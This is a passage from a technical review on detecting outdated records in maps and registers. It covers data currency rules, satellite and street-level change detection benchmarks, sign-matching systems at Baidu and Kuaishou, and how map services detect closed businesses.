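In their example, a company has three undated records for an employee called Mary, with different salaries, surnames and addresses. Three rules settle which values are current:

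1. Salaries at this company never go down, so the record with 80,000 is later than those with 50,000.
2. People go from single to married and from married to divorced, but never from married back to single. The record with the latest marital status also has the latest surname, so Mary is now called Dupont.
3. The record with the latest salary or marital status also has the latest address, which is 6 Main St.

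Copying was a problem in the restaurant data, but it is useful here. The company's department records contain managers' addresses copied from the employee records. If one employee record is later than another, the department record that copied from it is later too, and so is the budget it lists. For one department, the rules only narrow the choice to two records, but both list a budget of 6 million, so the answer is still certain.

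Fan and colleagues define a certain answer as one that is the same in every ordering of the records that obeys the rules. Sometimes an answer is certain even without rules. Wijsen (2011), in *Towards a Foundation of Data Currency*, gives the example of two undated records for a man called Bob, with different addresses and salaries. Both list him as married, so he is married whichever record is newer.

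The same reasoning could put undated shop listings in chronological order. If two directories have copied the bakery's entry from a review site, and one copy shows 212 reviews and the other 340, the copy with 340 is almost certainly later, because review counts seldom fall. If it also has a different phone number, that number is probably the newer one.

Checking every possible ordering soon becomes impractical, since ten undated records of one entity can be ordered in more than three million ways. Fan and colleagues prove that most of the problems they study are computationally intractable in general, although some useful special cases are easy. The conclusions also depend on the rules being correct. If Mary has taken a pay cut, the first rule gives the wrong salary, and the third may then give the wrong address.

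Even with perfect rules, the method finds only the latest of the stored values. If Mary has moved again and told nobody, the method will still return 6 Main St. For an entity with one record, such as the bakery, the only stored value is automatically the latest.

The rules can also expose a wrong match. Wijsen gives a pair of records with the same name, one for a single woman earning 80,000 and one for a married woman earning 50,000. The salary rule puts the single woman's record last and the marriage rule puts it first, so no ordering satisfies both. A rule may have an exception or one of the records may contain an error, but the records may also belong to two employees with the same name, neither of whom has changed status.

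## Change detection in satellite and aerial images

Satellite and aerial images can reveal changes that nobody has recorded, which a program that compares directories cannot detect. If a warehouse is demolished and nobody tells the national mapping agency, the next photograph of the site will still show bare ground. Suppose the agency's database lists the warehouse as building 4711, with an outline of its walls and the status "standing". The photograph is useful for updating that status only if a program can link the bare ground to the record for building 4711.

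### Lining up two images

The program first has to align both images to the same ground coordinates, so that a given pixel covers the same patch of land in both. The alignment is never exact. *The Multi-Temporal Urban Development SpaceNet Dataset* (Van Etten, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) reports that parts of its satellite images were occasionally 5 to 10 metres out of place.

Suppose an unchanged house is 14 metres square, about the median size in their dataset, and the second image is shifted 10 metres east. The two outlines of the house overlap by 56 square metres and together cover 336. Their *intersection over union* (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area, is 0.17. A program that requires an IoU of at least 0.25 to treat two outlines as the same building would report one house demolished and another built. A tilted camera causes a similar error with tall buildings. In an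 image taken 20 degrees off vertical, the roof of a 20-metre-tall building appears about 7 metres from its base.

The simplest way to compare the aligned images is to subtract one from the other and mark every pixel that differs by more than a threshold, but this also marks shadows that have moved and trees that have lost their leaves. Most of the recent programs are *Siamese* networks, which put both images through the same neural network. The network represents each part of an image by its texture and shape as well as its colour, and the program compares the two representations to estimate the probability that each pixel has changed.

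In *UrbanCDNet*, Omar and Park (2026) built a network of this kind for Korean cities. It also compares versions of the descriptions in which lighting differences have been reduced. On the image pairs whose lighting differed most, the network found changed pixels with an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for a standard Siamese network.

### Clouds and delays

Comparing images can reveal a change only after someone has taken a new image. France's mapping agency photographs each region from the air every three to four years, according to *FOTBCD* (Moubane, 2026). If a building is demolished at a random time, the next photograph is therefore taken one and a half to two years later, on average. Among 61,712 pairs of French images in *Remote Sensing Change Detection via Weak Temporal Supervision* (2026), the median gap between the two images was 36 months, and only 9% of pairs had a gap of less than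 30 months.

Satellites photograph the same place much more often than aircraft do, but usually in less detail. Van Etten and colleagues used monthly images with pixels about 4 metres wide, so the median building in their data covers only 12 pixels. The French aerial photographs have 20-centimetre pixels, so the same building would cover nearly 5,000.

Cloud can hide a building even when the satellite passes on time. The monthly images combine the clearest scenes from each month, and annotators masked the areas that were still cloudy. As with the persistence filter, a program should treat a masked building as unobserved, not missing. Radar works through cloud and at night, but comparing a radar image with a photograph is much harder than comparing two photographs because radar images look so different.

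### Changed pixels and changed buildings

A program can find most of the changed pixels in an image and still miss most of the changed buildings. Suppose a crew demolishes a warehouse that covers 10,000 pixels and nine sheds that cover 100 pixels each. A program that marks only the warehouse finds 92% of the changed pixels but only one of the ten changed buildings.

Omar and Park measured change detection by pixel and by whole building. In their 499 test pairs, an average of 7% of pixels had changed, and in half of the pairs it was less than 5%. The standard Siamese network reached an F1 of 0.71 for pixels but only 0.07 for buildings, where a match required an IoU of at least 0.3. Their own network scored 0.75 for pixels and 0.23 for buildings. A program can miss a building by breaking it into fragments, or by merging it with a neighbouring roof or car park, and still mark most of the right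 pixels.

Even a perfect outline of a changed area doesn't identify the building that changed. The program has to overlay the stored building outlines on that area to find out which building it is. It also has to determine what happened, because a demolition, an extension and a new roof can all change the same pixels.

### Starting from the stored outline

Another design compares the new image directly with the database, without using an old image. The program lays the outline of building 4711 over the new image and looks for a roof inside it. The result is tied to a specific record from the start, and differences in season or shadow between two images no longer matter. Gonthier, who reviewed change detection for national mapping agencies, considers this approach key, though neural networks are less accurate at it than at mapping which pixels have changed.

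If a new image shows no roof inside a building's recorded outline, the building may have been demolished, or the outline may have been drawn in the wrong place. An agency can't tell which from the new image alone, so it still needs the old image to decide whether to correct the record or close it.

A program can also use the old image but restrict the search to one object. In one scene from *Specialized Change Detection using Segment Anything* (2024), the vegetation changed widely and one building vanished, and the program flagged only the building. The program was tested on several scenes, too few to give a useful error rate.

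### Looking for a break in a series

With dozens of images, a program can learn how a place normally varies and distinguish seasonal changes, such as a tree losing its leaves every winter, from lasting ones, such as a demolished roof. One established method, CCDC, models how a pixel's colours change over time and flags a change when new images depart from the pattern. Another, LandTrendr, fits connected straight segments to the pixel's history and identifies changes from the points where the segments meet.

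A series of images can also reveal changes that cancel out between two dates. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FootprintNet*, point out that comparing only the first and last images misses a sequence such as construction, demolition and reconstruction.

Most methods for long image series still assume that each place changes at most once. Zhang and colleagues' network allows for building, demolition and rebuilding at the same site, and puts places with several changes in a separate category. But that category doesn't indicate whether a building stands there at the end, which is the information needed to update the record.

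### SpaceNet 7 and its tracking score

Van Etten and colleagues describe SpaceNet 7, a dataset for testing whether a program can follow individual buildings over time. It has about 24 monthly images of each of 101 places on six continents, chosen partly because they were growing fast. Five people spent seven months outlining 538,073 buildings and giving each one a number that stays the same from month to month. They checked doubtful cases against other months, because something that appeared and disappeared several times was unlikely to be a building.

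The score has two parts. For each month, the scorer pairs the program's outlines with the true ones wherever their IoU exceeds 0.25, using each outline at most once. Then

tracking = (pairs − number switches) / (pairs + half the unpaired outlines)

A number switch occurs when a building's outline has a different number from the one the program last gave that building. The second part, the change score, is an ordinary F1 that counts only outlines whose numbers appear for the first time. The total is a weighted harmonic mean that favours tracking:

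total = 5 × change × tracking / (4 × change + tracking)

Suppose a street has ten buildings, two of them new this month. The program finds eight of the ten, including one of the new ones, but swaps the ID numbers of two neighbouring old buildings. It also marks two buildings that don't exist, one of which it marks for the first time this month. The tracking score is (8 − 2) / (8 + 2), or 0.6. The change score is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5, and the combined score is 0.58.

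*The SpaceNet Multi-Temporal Urban Development Challenge* (Van Etten and Hogan, 2021) reports the results of a competition with 311 registrants. The organisers tested the leading programs on places the competitors had never seen.

| | Organisers' baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Finding buildings (F1) | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tracking | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Change | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.41 |

The winner tracked existing buildings fairly well but rarely identified a new building in the right month. Programs sometimes reported a building too early, perhaps because they classified construction work as a finished building.

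Results were also worse farther from the equator. The winner's change score was 0.30 for a site at 20 degrees latitude and 0.09 for one at 40 degrees. Van Etten and Hogan suspect that longer shadows and stronger seasonal changes are the cause, but did not test this.

The change score ignores demolitions, which is a more serious problem for building 4711. It counts only new buildings because construction was by far the most common change in the data. The winning team took advantage of this by assuming that buildings never disappear. Its program combined all the months to draw each building's outline once. It then averaged the probability of a building inside that outline for each month and looked for the month when the average rose. It would have listed a demolished warehouse as standing to the end of the series. The same calculation could look for a fall instead, using an agency's own outlines,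 but the competition gives no evidence of how well that would work.

Later researchers mostly did not use the building numbers. *PANGAEA* (2024) describes SpaceNet 7 as a common test of urban change detection and uses it to compare pairs of dates. *Continuous Urban Change Detection from Satellite Image Time Series* (2024) also uses it to detect change between dates, while *GEO-Bench-2* (2025) uses it only to find buildings in single images.

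### Finding the month of a change

Recent results on SpaceNet 7 therefore concern pixels. In *Information transmission*, Li, Wu and Hu (2025) compared a new network with the two established methods for finding breaks, using nine images of each place.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LandTrendr | 2% | 20% | 0.04 |
| CCDC | 10% | 37% | 0.16 |
| New network | 56% | 49% | 0.53 |

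Only about 1% of the pixels in the whole dataset had changed. The published scores imply that about 2.3% had changed in the test images, so a program that labeled every pixel unchanged would have been about 97.7% accurate, compared with 98.0% for the new network.

The comparison favours the network because it was trained on labelled SpaceNet images and the older methods were not. On a second dataset, which covers changes in all kinds of land, CCDC reached an F1 of 0.53 and the network 0.58. Finding breaks in single pixels seems to work better for fields and forests than for small buildings.

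Zhang and colleagues set a harder task, in which a program must also identify the interval when each pixel changed. On SpaceNet 7, their network had the highest average IoU across the possible answers of the nine methods they compared, at 20%. On another dataset, with only four images of each place, the network reached 80%. Another method scored slightly higher on SpaceNet 7 when choosing a nearby month earned partial credit. For a mapping agency, getting a demolition date wrong by a month would matter much less than missing the demolition.

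### Demolished and damaged buildings

Moubane's French dataset is closer to an agency's task, because 4,000 of its image pairs label individual buildings as new, demolished or unchanged. The larger part of the dataset has 27,871 pairs from 28 of France's departments, with six to ten years between the two images, and merges new and demolished buildings into a single "change" label. Moubane reports results only for the merged label, so they don't show how well a program finds demolitions.

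The training labels came from comparing successive editions of France's official building database, so they can miss changes that nobody entered, as can labels from Wikipedia's edit history. People checked all the labels in the test areas.

Another way to test whether a program can detect demolition is to show it pictures of construction in reverse order, as *Remote Sensing Change Detection via Weak Temporal Supervision* does. The results were good, but the test is probably easier than the real task, because a meadow before construction may look quite different from the rubble after a demolition.

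Disasters provide many more examples of lost buildings. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition based on about 291,000 buildings in 16 disasters. Given a photograph from before the event and a radar image from after it, programs had to outline every building and label it intact, damaged or destroyed. The main measure was *mean average precision*, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision and recall over the three labels and over increasingly strict requirements for the outline.

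A team's rank on disasters in the training data was a poor guide to its rank on new disasters. On new images of disasters in the training data, the best program scored 0.513. The final test used a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica, neither of which was in the training data. That program scored 0.069 on the final test, where a different team had the best score, 0.182.

An agency that already has accurate building outlines would have an easier task, since these scores also penalise badly drawn outlines. But it would face the same problem with unfamiliar events. Many earlier damage results do not include a test on such events. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024), for example, uses a collection of images from 22 disasters, and its test images all come from events that are also in the training data.

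The base rates are also far higher than in an ordinary year, so precision would be lower in routine use. In the California images, for example, the fire had destroyed 4,729 of 7,321 buildings (65%).

### Do newer designs work better?

Researchers publish new networks for change detection almost weekly, usually with slightly higher scores than the last. *A Change Detection Reality Check* (Corley, Robinson and Ortiz, 2024) tested whether these gains were real progress by comparing recent designs with U-Net, a general-purpose network from 2015.

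On LEVIR-CD, a set of 637 image pairs, the best U-Net version reached an F1 of 90.5%, compared with 91.8% for the best newer design. On WHU-CD, which covers one city in New Zealand, Corley and colleagues found that many papers had used a faulty copy of the data, in which about 85% of the test images were also in the training set. They retrained three newer designs on the original division of the data. Averaged over ten runs, these scored between 73% and 79%, and the best U-Net version scored 82%.

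The first comparison is less fair than the second because it compares the best of ten U-Net runs with figures copied from other papers. Even with that advantage, U-Net did not quite match the leading method. The stronger finding is that some of the apparent progress on WHU-CD came from leaked test images.

*A comprehensive and trustworthy benchmark of AI methods for change detection* (Tomanič, Baudhuin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten designs on ten datasets, all trained in the same way. A Siamese U-Net pretrained on ordinary photographs had the highest average IoU, 0.793, and came first on seven datasets. The next two designs scored 0.780 and 0.771. When every network was trained from scratch, the U-Net came third with 0.722, behind two designs at 0.739 and 0.738. Its lead therefore depends on pretraining, which two of the newer designs did not have.

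These averages give equal weight to changed and unchanged areas, so a program that marks nothing can score almost 0.5 where little has changed. On tilted aerial images, the designs averaged only 0.544 even with earlier training. Tilt may not be the only reason, because Tomanič and colleagues shrank every image to 256 pixels across, which reduced the tilted images to an eighth of their original width and would have blurred small buildings.

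Omar and Park's results partly support the reality check. A newer general-purpose design tied with their U-Net baseline at an F1 of 0.71. Their own network did better, and extra training on the edges of buildings helped it most. This suggests that designing for a particular task can still help, especially for recognising whole buildings. Neither Corley and colleagues nor Tomanič and colleagues scored whole buildings, so their rankings might not hold for that task.

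The source of the training images matters far more than these design differences. Moubane trained the same network on different datasets. When trained on images from Texas, it reached an IoU of 0.74 on other images from that dataset and 0.30 on the French images. When trained on images from New Zealand, it reached 0.89 on other New Zealand images and 0.34 on the French ones. Training on images from varied regions of France gave 0.82 on other French images and 0.70 on the New Zealand images, but only 0.30 on those from Texas.

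### From the image to the official map

Researchers have worked on change detection since the 1990s, but Gonthier finds that it has had "few significant operational impacts". One reason is that agencies have to decide which changes count. A program that flags a new porch has detected a real change, but if the database's rules exclude porches, it has wasted the checker's time. Programs also flag old database mistakes as changes, because the recorded outline and the image disagree.

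Wrong flags waste more staff time when staff review a whole area at a time. Suppose a program wrongly flags 2% of unchanged buildings, and each map sheet has 50 buildings. If no building on a sheet has changed, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Staff would have to open almost two-thirds of the unchanged sheets.

To save that work, an agency needs to know where it can safely skip checking. Gonthier calls this *no-change detection* and says researchers have hardly studied it. The usual approach is to treat an area with no flags as unchanged, but current tools flag too much in order to miss fewer changes, so few areas have no flags. Raising the threshold would clear more sheets, but it would also make it more likely that building 4711 was on one of them.

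Gonthier adds that there is no established way to test a new method inside an agency's mapping process, and suggests experiments that measure how useful it is to the people doing the work. An informative trial would give some staff the program's flags and others the usual materials, then record how much time each group spent and which changes it missed. Pixel-level benchmark scores don't include those figures, and they usually leave out the work of aligning images and correcting their colours, which an agency has to do every time.

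Besides images, an agency gets much of its information from administrative documents, local newspapers and other text. A demolition permit could prompt staff to look at building 4711 before the next flight, and the photograph from that flight could then confirm the demolition. Gonthier notes that researchers still mostly study these sources separately.

### Changes under the same roof

An aerial image can't show that a bakery has closed, that a shop has a new owner or that an office has become a flat, unless the outside of the building also changes. More frequent or sharper photographs of the roof would not help. A building's appearance can also change when its status has not, as when a bakery gets a new roof but stays open.

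An aerial photograph that shows a bakery's building still standing rules out closure by demolition. Suppose bakeries have a closure hazard of 0.1 a year and 5% of closed bakeries also lose their building. A bakery found open a year ago is still open with probability 90.5%. If a new photograph shows the building standing, the probability rises to 90.9%.

A database that covers both buildings and businesses needs a separate observation date for each status. The photograph is good evidence that the building was standing that day, but if its date also replaces the date of the surveyor's visit, the estimated probability that the bakery is open wrongly rises from 90.5% to 100%.

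## Change detection in street-level images

A camera in the street can see the bakery's sign, which an aerial photograph can't show. If a café's name now hangs over the door, the map's record is probably out of date. To reach that conclusion, a program has to connect the photograph to one record:

1. It finds out where the camera was and, if possible, which way it was pointing.
2. It looks for shop signs in the picture and ignores advertisements and traffic signs.
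3. It reads each sign, or converts the image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that comes out similar for two pictures of the same sign.
4. It compares the result with the records of nearby places.
5. It decides whether the shop is unchanged, replaced or unknown.

A sign that matches the bakery's record suggests no change, and a different name over the same door suggests that another business has replaced it. If the program finds no sign, the conclusion depends on why it found none.

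### When no sign appears

A year after the surveyor's visit, the probability that the bakery is still open is 0.90. Suppose a program then fails to find the bakery's sign in a new photograph. Vans and trees block the sign in a quarter of photographs, the program misses 5% of signs in plain view, and bakeries take their signs down when they close.

| What the program knows | Probability that the bakery is open |
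|---|---|
| It found no sign, for an unknown reason | 0.72 |
| Something blocked the view | 0.90 |
| The spot was in plain view and had no readable sign | 0.31 |

As with the persistence filter, a blocked view counts as no observation, while a bare wall in plain view is strong evidence of closure. A program that doesn't distinguish these cases gives both bakeries a probability of 0.72, which is too low for one and far too high for the other.

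Signs can also stay up after businesses close. If two in five closed bakeries leave their signs up, seeing a bakery's sign raises the probability that the bakery is open only from 0.90 to 0.96.

One way to tell a hidden object from a missing one is to check whether the camera or scanner recorded anything behind the spot where the object should be. *Online Geometric Change Detection via Scene Decomposition* (Thorne, Chua and colleagues, 2026) uses this check on a robot that maps its surroundings with a laser scanner. If an object appears in only one of two passes, the program reports a change only if the other pass recorded a surface behind the object's position, which shows that nothing blocked the view.

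In a test on two patrols with 22 planned changes, such as a backpack left on the ground and a car door opened, the program found 97.8% of the changes on average. A change counted as found if the detection covered at least half of the object. The program made about four false detections per patrol. Without the check for hidden objects, it made more than 400.

The laser scanner compares shapes, so it would miss a new name painted on the old signboard. But the same check could show whether a sign-reading program had a clear view. *Visual Chronicles* (2025) relies on written instructions instead. It prompts a multimodal model to look for shopfronts that have become vacant or changed occupier, and the prompt includes a warning that parked lorries and cars may hide things.

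### Comparing two photographs of a shop

In *Did it change?*, Revaud, Heo and colleagues (2019) trained a program to find changed shops without reading their signs. They photographed two shopping malls twice and recorded the exact position of each camera. In one mall, 16 of 281 places (5.7%) changed in six months. In the other, 6 of 297 (2.0%) changed in three months. These changes include shops that appeared, disappeared or were replaced.

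The program uses the floor plan to work out which stretches of wall each photograph shows. It pairs old and new photographs with overlapping views and scores how alike they are. The score comes from a neural network trained on sets of three photographs, two of which show the same part of a shop. Training adjusts the network's embeddings until those two are closer to each other than to the third. The program flags a stretch of wall only if no pair of photographs showing it looks alike, so one good match prevents a flag even if the other photographs are poor.

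Revaud and colleagues trained the program on each mall in turn and tested it on the other. The table gives average precision, which is high when the program ranks real changes near the top. It also gives the chance that a changed spot ranks above an unchanged one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

| Method of comparison | Average precision | Chance of correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on shops | 0.485 | 0.846 |
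| Network trained only on general photographs | 0.296 | 0.793 |
| Matching small visual details | 0.134 | 0.763 |
| Recognising 352 known logos | 0.068 | 0.675 |

Logo recognition did worst because many of the photographs contained none of the 352 logos. An independent bakery's sign wouldn't be among them either.

With only 22 changes in total, and six in one mall, a single shop could shift these scores noticeably. The scores also count spots on a wall, so a wide shop affects them more than a narrow one. Someone still has to work out which record to correct, because the program doesn't find the boundaries between shops.

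The rule that one good match is enough can also make the program miss a real change. In training, two photographs with enough overlap count as alike if they share any part of one shop. If both show an unchanged florist next to the former bakery, the program may score them as alike and treat the bakery's wall as unchanged too.

Detecting changes is easier in malls than on streets, where Gonthier lists lighting, viewpoint, obstructions and shadows as sources of false changes. Differences between cameras can also cause false changes. In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, Tan (2026) made two images from each of 40 street panoramas, one with a dashcam's narrow view and one with an action camera's wide view. Each pair showed the same moment, so nothing could have changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, still reported a physical change in 23 of the 40 pairs, including six changes to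 building facades. When Tan converted both images to a common camera view, the number fell to two.

Even two false alarms in 40 would be a lot on an ordinary street. If 2% of shops had changed, as in the second mall, a program that caught every change and wrongly flagged 5% of the unchanged shops would have a precision of 29%.

Tan also asked the model to score streets on qualities such as wealth, greenery and the condition of buildings. On average, redevelopment raised the scores for wealth and building condition, but changes in the scores were a poor way to tell whether a particular location had been redeveloped. Among the tenth of cases where the scores had changed most, one in five involved redevelopment, compared with one in twelve overall. Three-quarters of the redeveloped cases were outside that tenth.

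### Matching signs to records at Baidu Maps

If there is no old photograph, a program can compare a new one with the stored record. *DuMapper* (Fan, Huang and Wang, 2022) describes how Baidu Maps does this in China. Baidu pays people to photograph shops, and expert mappers used to match each photograph to a record by hand.

The first version of DuMapper copies the experts' procedure. It retrieves the places near the camera, often thousands of them, and reads the sign. A second model, trained on typical mistakes in reading signs whose names Baidu already knew, corrects the reading. The program then picks the record with the most similar name. If several places share that name, it also compares how the signs look.

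The second version combines the sign's image and coordinates into one embedding, without reading the sign, and searches for the closest embedding among the stored places. Its most accurate form retrieves the ten closest places and compares them in more detail. Fan and colleagues tested each version on live photographs.

| | Correct matches | Photographs per second |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 75.2% | 3.0 |
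| Second version, closest place only | 85.1% | 152 |
| Second version, ten places compared | 90.9% | 7.4 |
| One expert mapper | 94.5% | 0.007 |

Baidu has used DuMapper since June 2018. By the end of 2021, the system had carried out 405 million verifications, which Fan and colleagues equate to the work of 800 expert mappers.

The accuracy figures measure how often the program linked a visible sign to the right record, not how many closed shops it found. If the program matched the café's sign to the bakery's record, it would wrongly confirm that the bakery was still there. If the premises were empty, there would be no sign to match, and the bakery's record would go unverified.

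Fan and colleagues also report that 74.5% of places on Baidu Maps had their attributes updated in 2020, citing *GEDIT* (2021), an earlier Baidu paper. Attributes include opening hours and contact details, and an update can be a correction or a late addition, so this figure is not a closure rate.

They leave automatic deletion to future work, but suggest that an old place has very likely closed if a new one has the same coordinates. This rule would detect the bakery's closure once the café moved in, but not while the premises were empty. It could also delete shops that are still trading in a shared building, where several correct records may have almost the same coordinates.

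### An agent that edits the database

In *MAPS*, Ruan, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a newer system that the Chinese video company Kuaishou uses to turn street photographs into database edits. A small vision-language model extracts the text from each image, groups the words that belong to each shop and marks any cut off by the edge of the image. An agent built on a larger model then compares each shop with five likely records. If the evidence is weak or contradictory, the agent can consult a map, search the web or examine the photograph again.

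For each shop, it chooses one of four actions:

- create a new record
- update an existing record
- skip the shop because its record is already correct
- discard the observation because the evidence is too poor.

In the main test, reviewers judged the system's decisions on 197 dashcam images, using 315 shops as a common reference. The system correctly decided whether to match a shop to a particular record, create a new record or discard the observation 84.8% of the time. The best alternative, which used a general-purpose model to extract the text and the same agent to make the decisions, scored 69.6%. Replacing the agent with a conventional matching program reduced the score to 45.8%.

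Ruan and colleagues also tested the agent on 441 shops whose details people had already checked. They left out ambiguous and low-quality cases, so this test doesn't show how the agent handles barely legible signs. In use, the system has processed more than 100,000 images, taking about 21 seconds for each, compared with 90 for a person.

None of the four actions marks a shop as closed. Ruan and colleagues explain that a shop's absence from one image does not reliably show that it has closed, and that detecting closures would require several images of the same location taken at different times. The system could therefore create a record for the café and leave the bakery's record open.

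The system also lacks the information to interpret a missing sign. It assumes the camera's direction is unknown and uses the camera's position as the shop's position. In the matches reviewers confirmed, the two positions were 38.6 metres apart on average, or about six shops if shopfronts are six metres wide. A readable name lets the system identify a shop despite this error, but an empty shopfront has no name to match.

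In one of their examples, a misread character made a known shop look like a new one, so simpler programs recommended creating a second record. The agent found the existing record by checking the web and a map. Under the deletion rule that Fan and colleagues suggest, the duplicate could have caused the program to delete the record of a shop that was still open.

### Road maps and artificial changes

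Some self-driving cars carry detailed maps of lanes and pedestrian crossings, which go out of date when a road crew repaints the street. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, built the first public dataset of real changes to such maps. They searched thousands of hours of driving in six North American cities and collected more than 200 short recordings that contained a change.

They divided the cities into squares 30 metres across. Among squares that the cars visited at least five times, about 0.7 in every thousand changed over five months in Palo Alto and 6.8 in Pittsburgh. Including squares visited only once lowered Pittsburgh's figure to 5.2, presumably because cars miss some changes on streets they rarely visit. The chance of encountering a change on any one visit to a square was about 1 in 18,000.

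Real changes are too rare to record on a planned drive, so Lambert and Hays kept the ones they had for testing and trained their programs on artificial ones. Because realistic camera images are hard to fake and maps are easy to edit, they altered only the map, for example by deleting a crossing or adding a bicycle lane. Adding a nonexistent crossing to the map creates the same mismatch as removing a real one from the road.

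The table gives balanced accuracy over changed and unchanged scenes. The front-view rows cover changes visible to the front camera, and the other rows cover all changes within 20 metres.

| Information given to the program | Artificial changes | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera and map | 84% | 73% |
| View from above and map | 91% | 67% |
| Map only, front view | 84% | 54% |
| Map only, from above | 89% | 58% |

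The programs given only the map did almost as well on artificial changes as those also given images of the road. They had learned to recognise edited maps, partly by their asymmetrical crossings and lane markings. A program can therefore do well on tests with artificial changes by spotting the researchers' edits, and the same risk applies to the artificial outdated facts used to test DEAN.

Another reason for the gap, according to *M3TR* (2024), is that real changes follow local patterns and leave most of the map unchanged, while artificial changes are often inconsistent with the sensor data.

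The best program detected 72% of real changes and correctly identified 74% of unchanged scenes. If those rates applied to every square a car entered, only about one flag in 6,500 would mark a real change. Many cars in a fleet would have to flag the same change before anyone edited the map, and their errors would have to be largely independent.

Later results are not much better. In *RTMap*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) also trained their program on altered maps and tested it on real additions and removals of crossings. It correctly classified 48.9% of changed cases and 66.0% of unchanged ones, an average of 57%. Lambert and Hays's method averaged 54% on the same test.

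Hidden road markings cause the same confusion as hidden shop signs. Lambert and Hays use laser measurements to leave out any part of the map that lies behind a nearer object, so a lorry parked on a crossing doesn't look like a deleted crossing. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that one vehicle's limited view can still lead to false detections of change.

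### How often a camera must return

Two clear photographs can show that a shopfront changed between the dates they were taken, but not exactly when. They can't show a change of owner if the shop keeps the same sign and looks the same.

In Tan's data from five American cities, the median gap between successive Google Street View photographs of the same unchanged place was about 1.4 years. Google's cars may have passed more often, because only 51% of the panoramas in the original dataset were still available in August 2026. A map company that plans to compare photographs should therefore keep its own copies.

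Suppose shops close at a rate of 0.1 a year and a car photographs each one every 1.4 years. Even if the program recognised every closure at the next clear view, about 7% of the records would be stale at any given time. If something blocked the view on a quarter of visits, the figure would be about 11%. To keep it at 2%, the car would have to return about every five months with a clear view every time, or every three months with those obstructions. The figures with obstructions assume that a blocked view on one visit doesn't make a blocked view on the next more likely, which is probably true of a van but not of a tree.

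More visits would not help if the baker left the sign up and the program checked only signs. The program would also have to detect whether the shop was still trading. Closed shutters in photographs from several weekday mornings would be good evidence that the shop had closed permanently, unless all the photographs were taken during the same two-week holiday.

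## Map services and public registers in use

To find closed shops, map companies use photographs of shopfronts, collect reports from customers and owners, telephone businesses, read websites and look for places that people have stopped visiting. Most public information about these systems comes from the companies themselves, which describe their signals in detail but seldom publish error rates.

### Signals that a shop has closed

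Google says it updates its map from signs in Street View photographs, business websites, owners, more than 150 million volunteer contributors, and over 10,000 local governments and other organisations.

*How AI and imagery build a self-updating map* (Bolling and Bohl, 2022), by two Google product managers, explains how Google combines signals to correct opening hours. Its example is a lemonade shop whose owner has not updated its listing for over a year. The map lists the shop as closed on Thursday afternoons, but location data show that it is busiest then, so the listed hours are probably wrong. Google predicts the correct hours from the shop's website, any opening-hours sign visible in Street View and the hours of similar shops nearby, then asks users and the owner to confirm them. In nine countries, an automated system also phones businesses to ask about their hours.

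A closed shop that the map lists as open is harder to detect than the opposite error. A crowd in the lemonade shop on a Thursday is strong evidence that it is open on Thursdays, but an empty shop may have closed for good, be shut for the day, or be short of customers. Similarly, a phone call confirms that a bakery is still in business if the baker answers, but an unanswered call doesn't establish that it has closed.

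Amap, a Chinese map service, uses several signs to detect that a place has closed. According to Amap Tech's *How AI‑Driven Data Mining Revives POI Freshness*, the service's first programs searched its listings for reviews that mentioned a closure, titles that contained both an old and a new name, and places that shared an address or phone number. Later programs checked for declining activity, such as fewer navigation requests.

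That doesn't work for places such as cash machines, which have no clear pattern of use, so Amap also looks for failed trips. If a driver arrives and immediately asks for directions to somewhere else, the first place may no longer be there. The newest programs follow groups of people who depend on a place, presumably including its staff. This could help with the locksmith who has few customers but still goes to work every day.

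Failed trips are an unusual kind of evidence because the map's own mistake produces them. If the map sends customers to a bakery that has shut down, some of them will search for another bakery from the doorstep. An outdated listing that nobody follows produces no such evidence, but it also does little harm. Amap Tech gives no figures for how many closures any of these methods finds.

Foursquare's announcement of its "closed" model mentions more than 3,000 possible clues to whether a place has closed, besides missing check-ins and photographs. The model gives each place one of five labels, from "very likely closed" to "very likely open". Staff label a sample of places for training and testing, with extra examples of difficult kinds. The company reports that the model found almost 700,000 more closed restaurants in the United States, and that precision and recall for open places both rose by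 around 20%. It doesn't give the starting figures, so readers can't tell how many errors remain. Foursquare later reported moving an average of a quarter of "unsure" places to other labels across six countries, which is an improvement only if the new labels are correct.

In May 2026, Overture Maps blanked the operating status of every place in its dataset. It now enters a status only where it is receiving evidence, such as foot traffic or online activity recorded by Meta, TomTom, Tripadvisor and Uber. By the end of June it had refreshed 8.5 million places in the United States. Previously, users could not distinguish a shop that was busy last week from one that nobody had checked for years. A blank is the right entry for an empty bakery whose status is unknown, but an open locksmith with little recorded activity may also get one.

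### False reports of closure

In 2011, people began marking open businesses as closed on Google Maps. At the time, a single unreviewed edit could add the public label "Reported to be closed. Not true?" to a listing. Russell (2011), a Google product manager, wrote in *Combatting Spammy Closed Listing Labels on Google Maps* that the company had learned of the abuse from blogs about two weeks before the *New York Times* covered it. Eight days after that post, Google removed the label and began showing a closure only after reviewing the report and judging it accurate.

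Reports from strangers are good evidence only when few people have a reason to lie. Suppose that 10% of the bakeries on a map have closed, and that customers report 30% of the closed ones and mistakenly report 0.5% of the open ones. A reported bakery then has an 87% chance of having closed. If rivals also file false reports about another 5% of the open bakeries, that chance falls to 38%.

Google's new rule protected open businesses, but when a shop really had closed, people who might have seen the interim warning now saw nothing until someone at Google had reviewed the report. Russell does not give the number of false reports or the usual review time, so we can't calculate which rule caused less harm.

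### Forecasting which shops will close

Falling visits can also precede a closure. In *The Role of Urban Mobility in Retail Business Survival*, D'Silva, Jayarajah and colleagues (2018) used Foursquare check-ins from ten cities, and taxi trips in New York and Singapore, to predict which venues would close within six months. They based the predictions on data from January to June 2013 and tested them against data from July to December.

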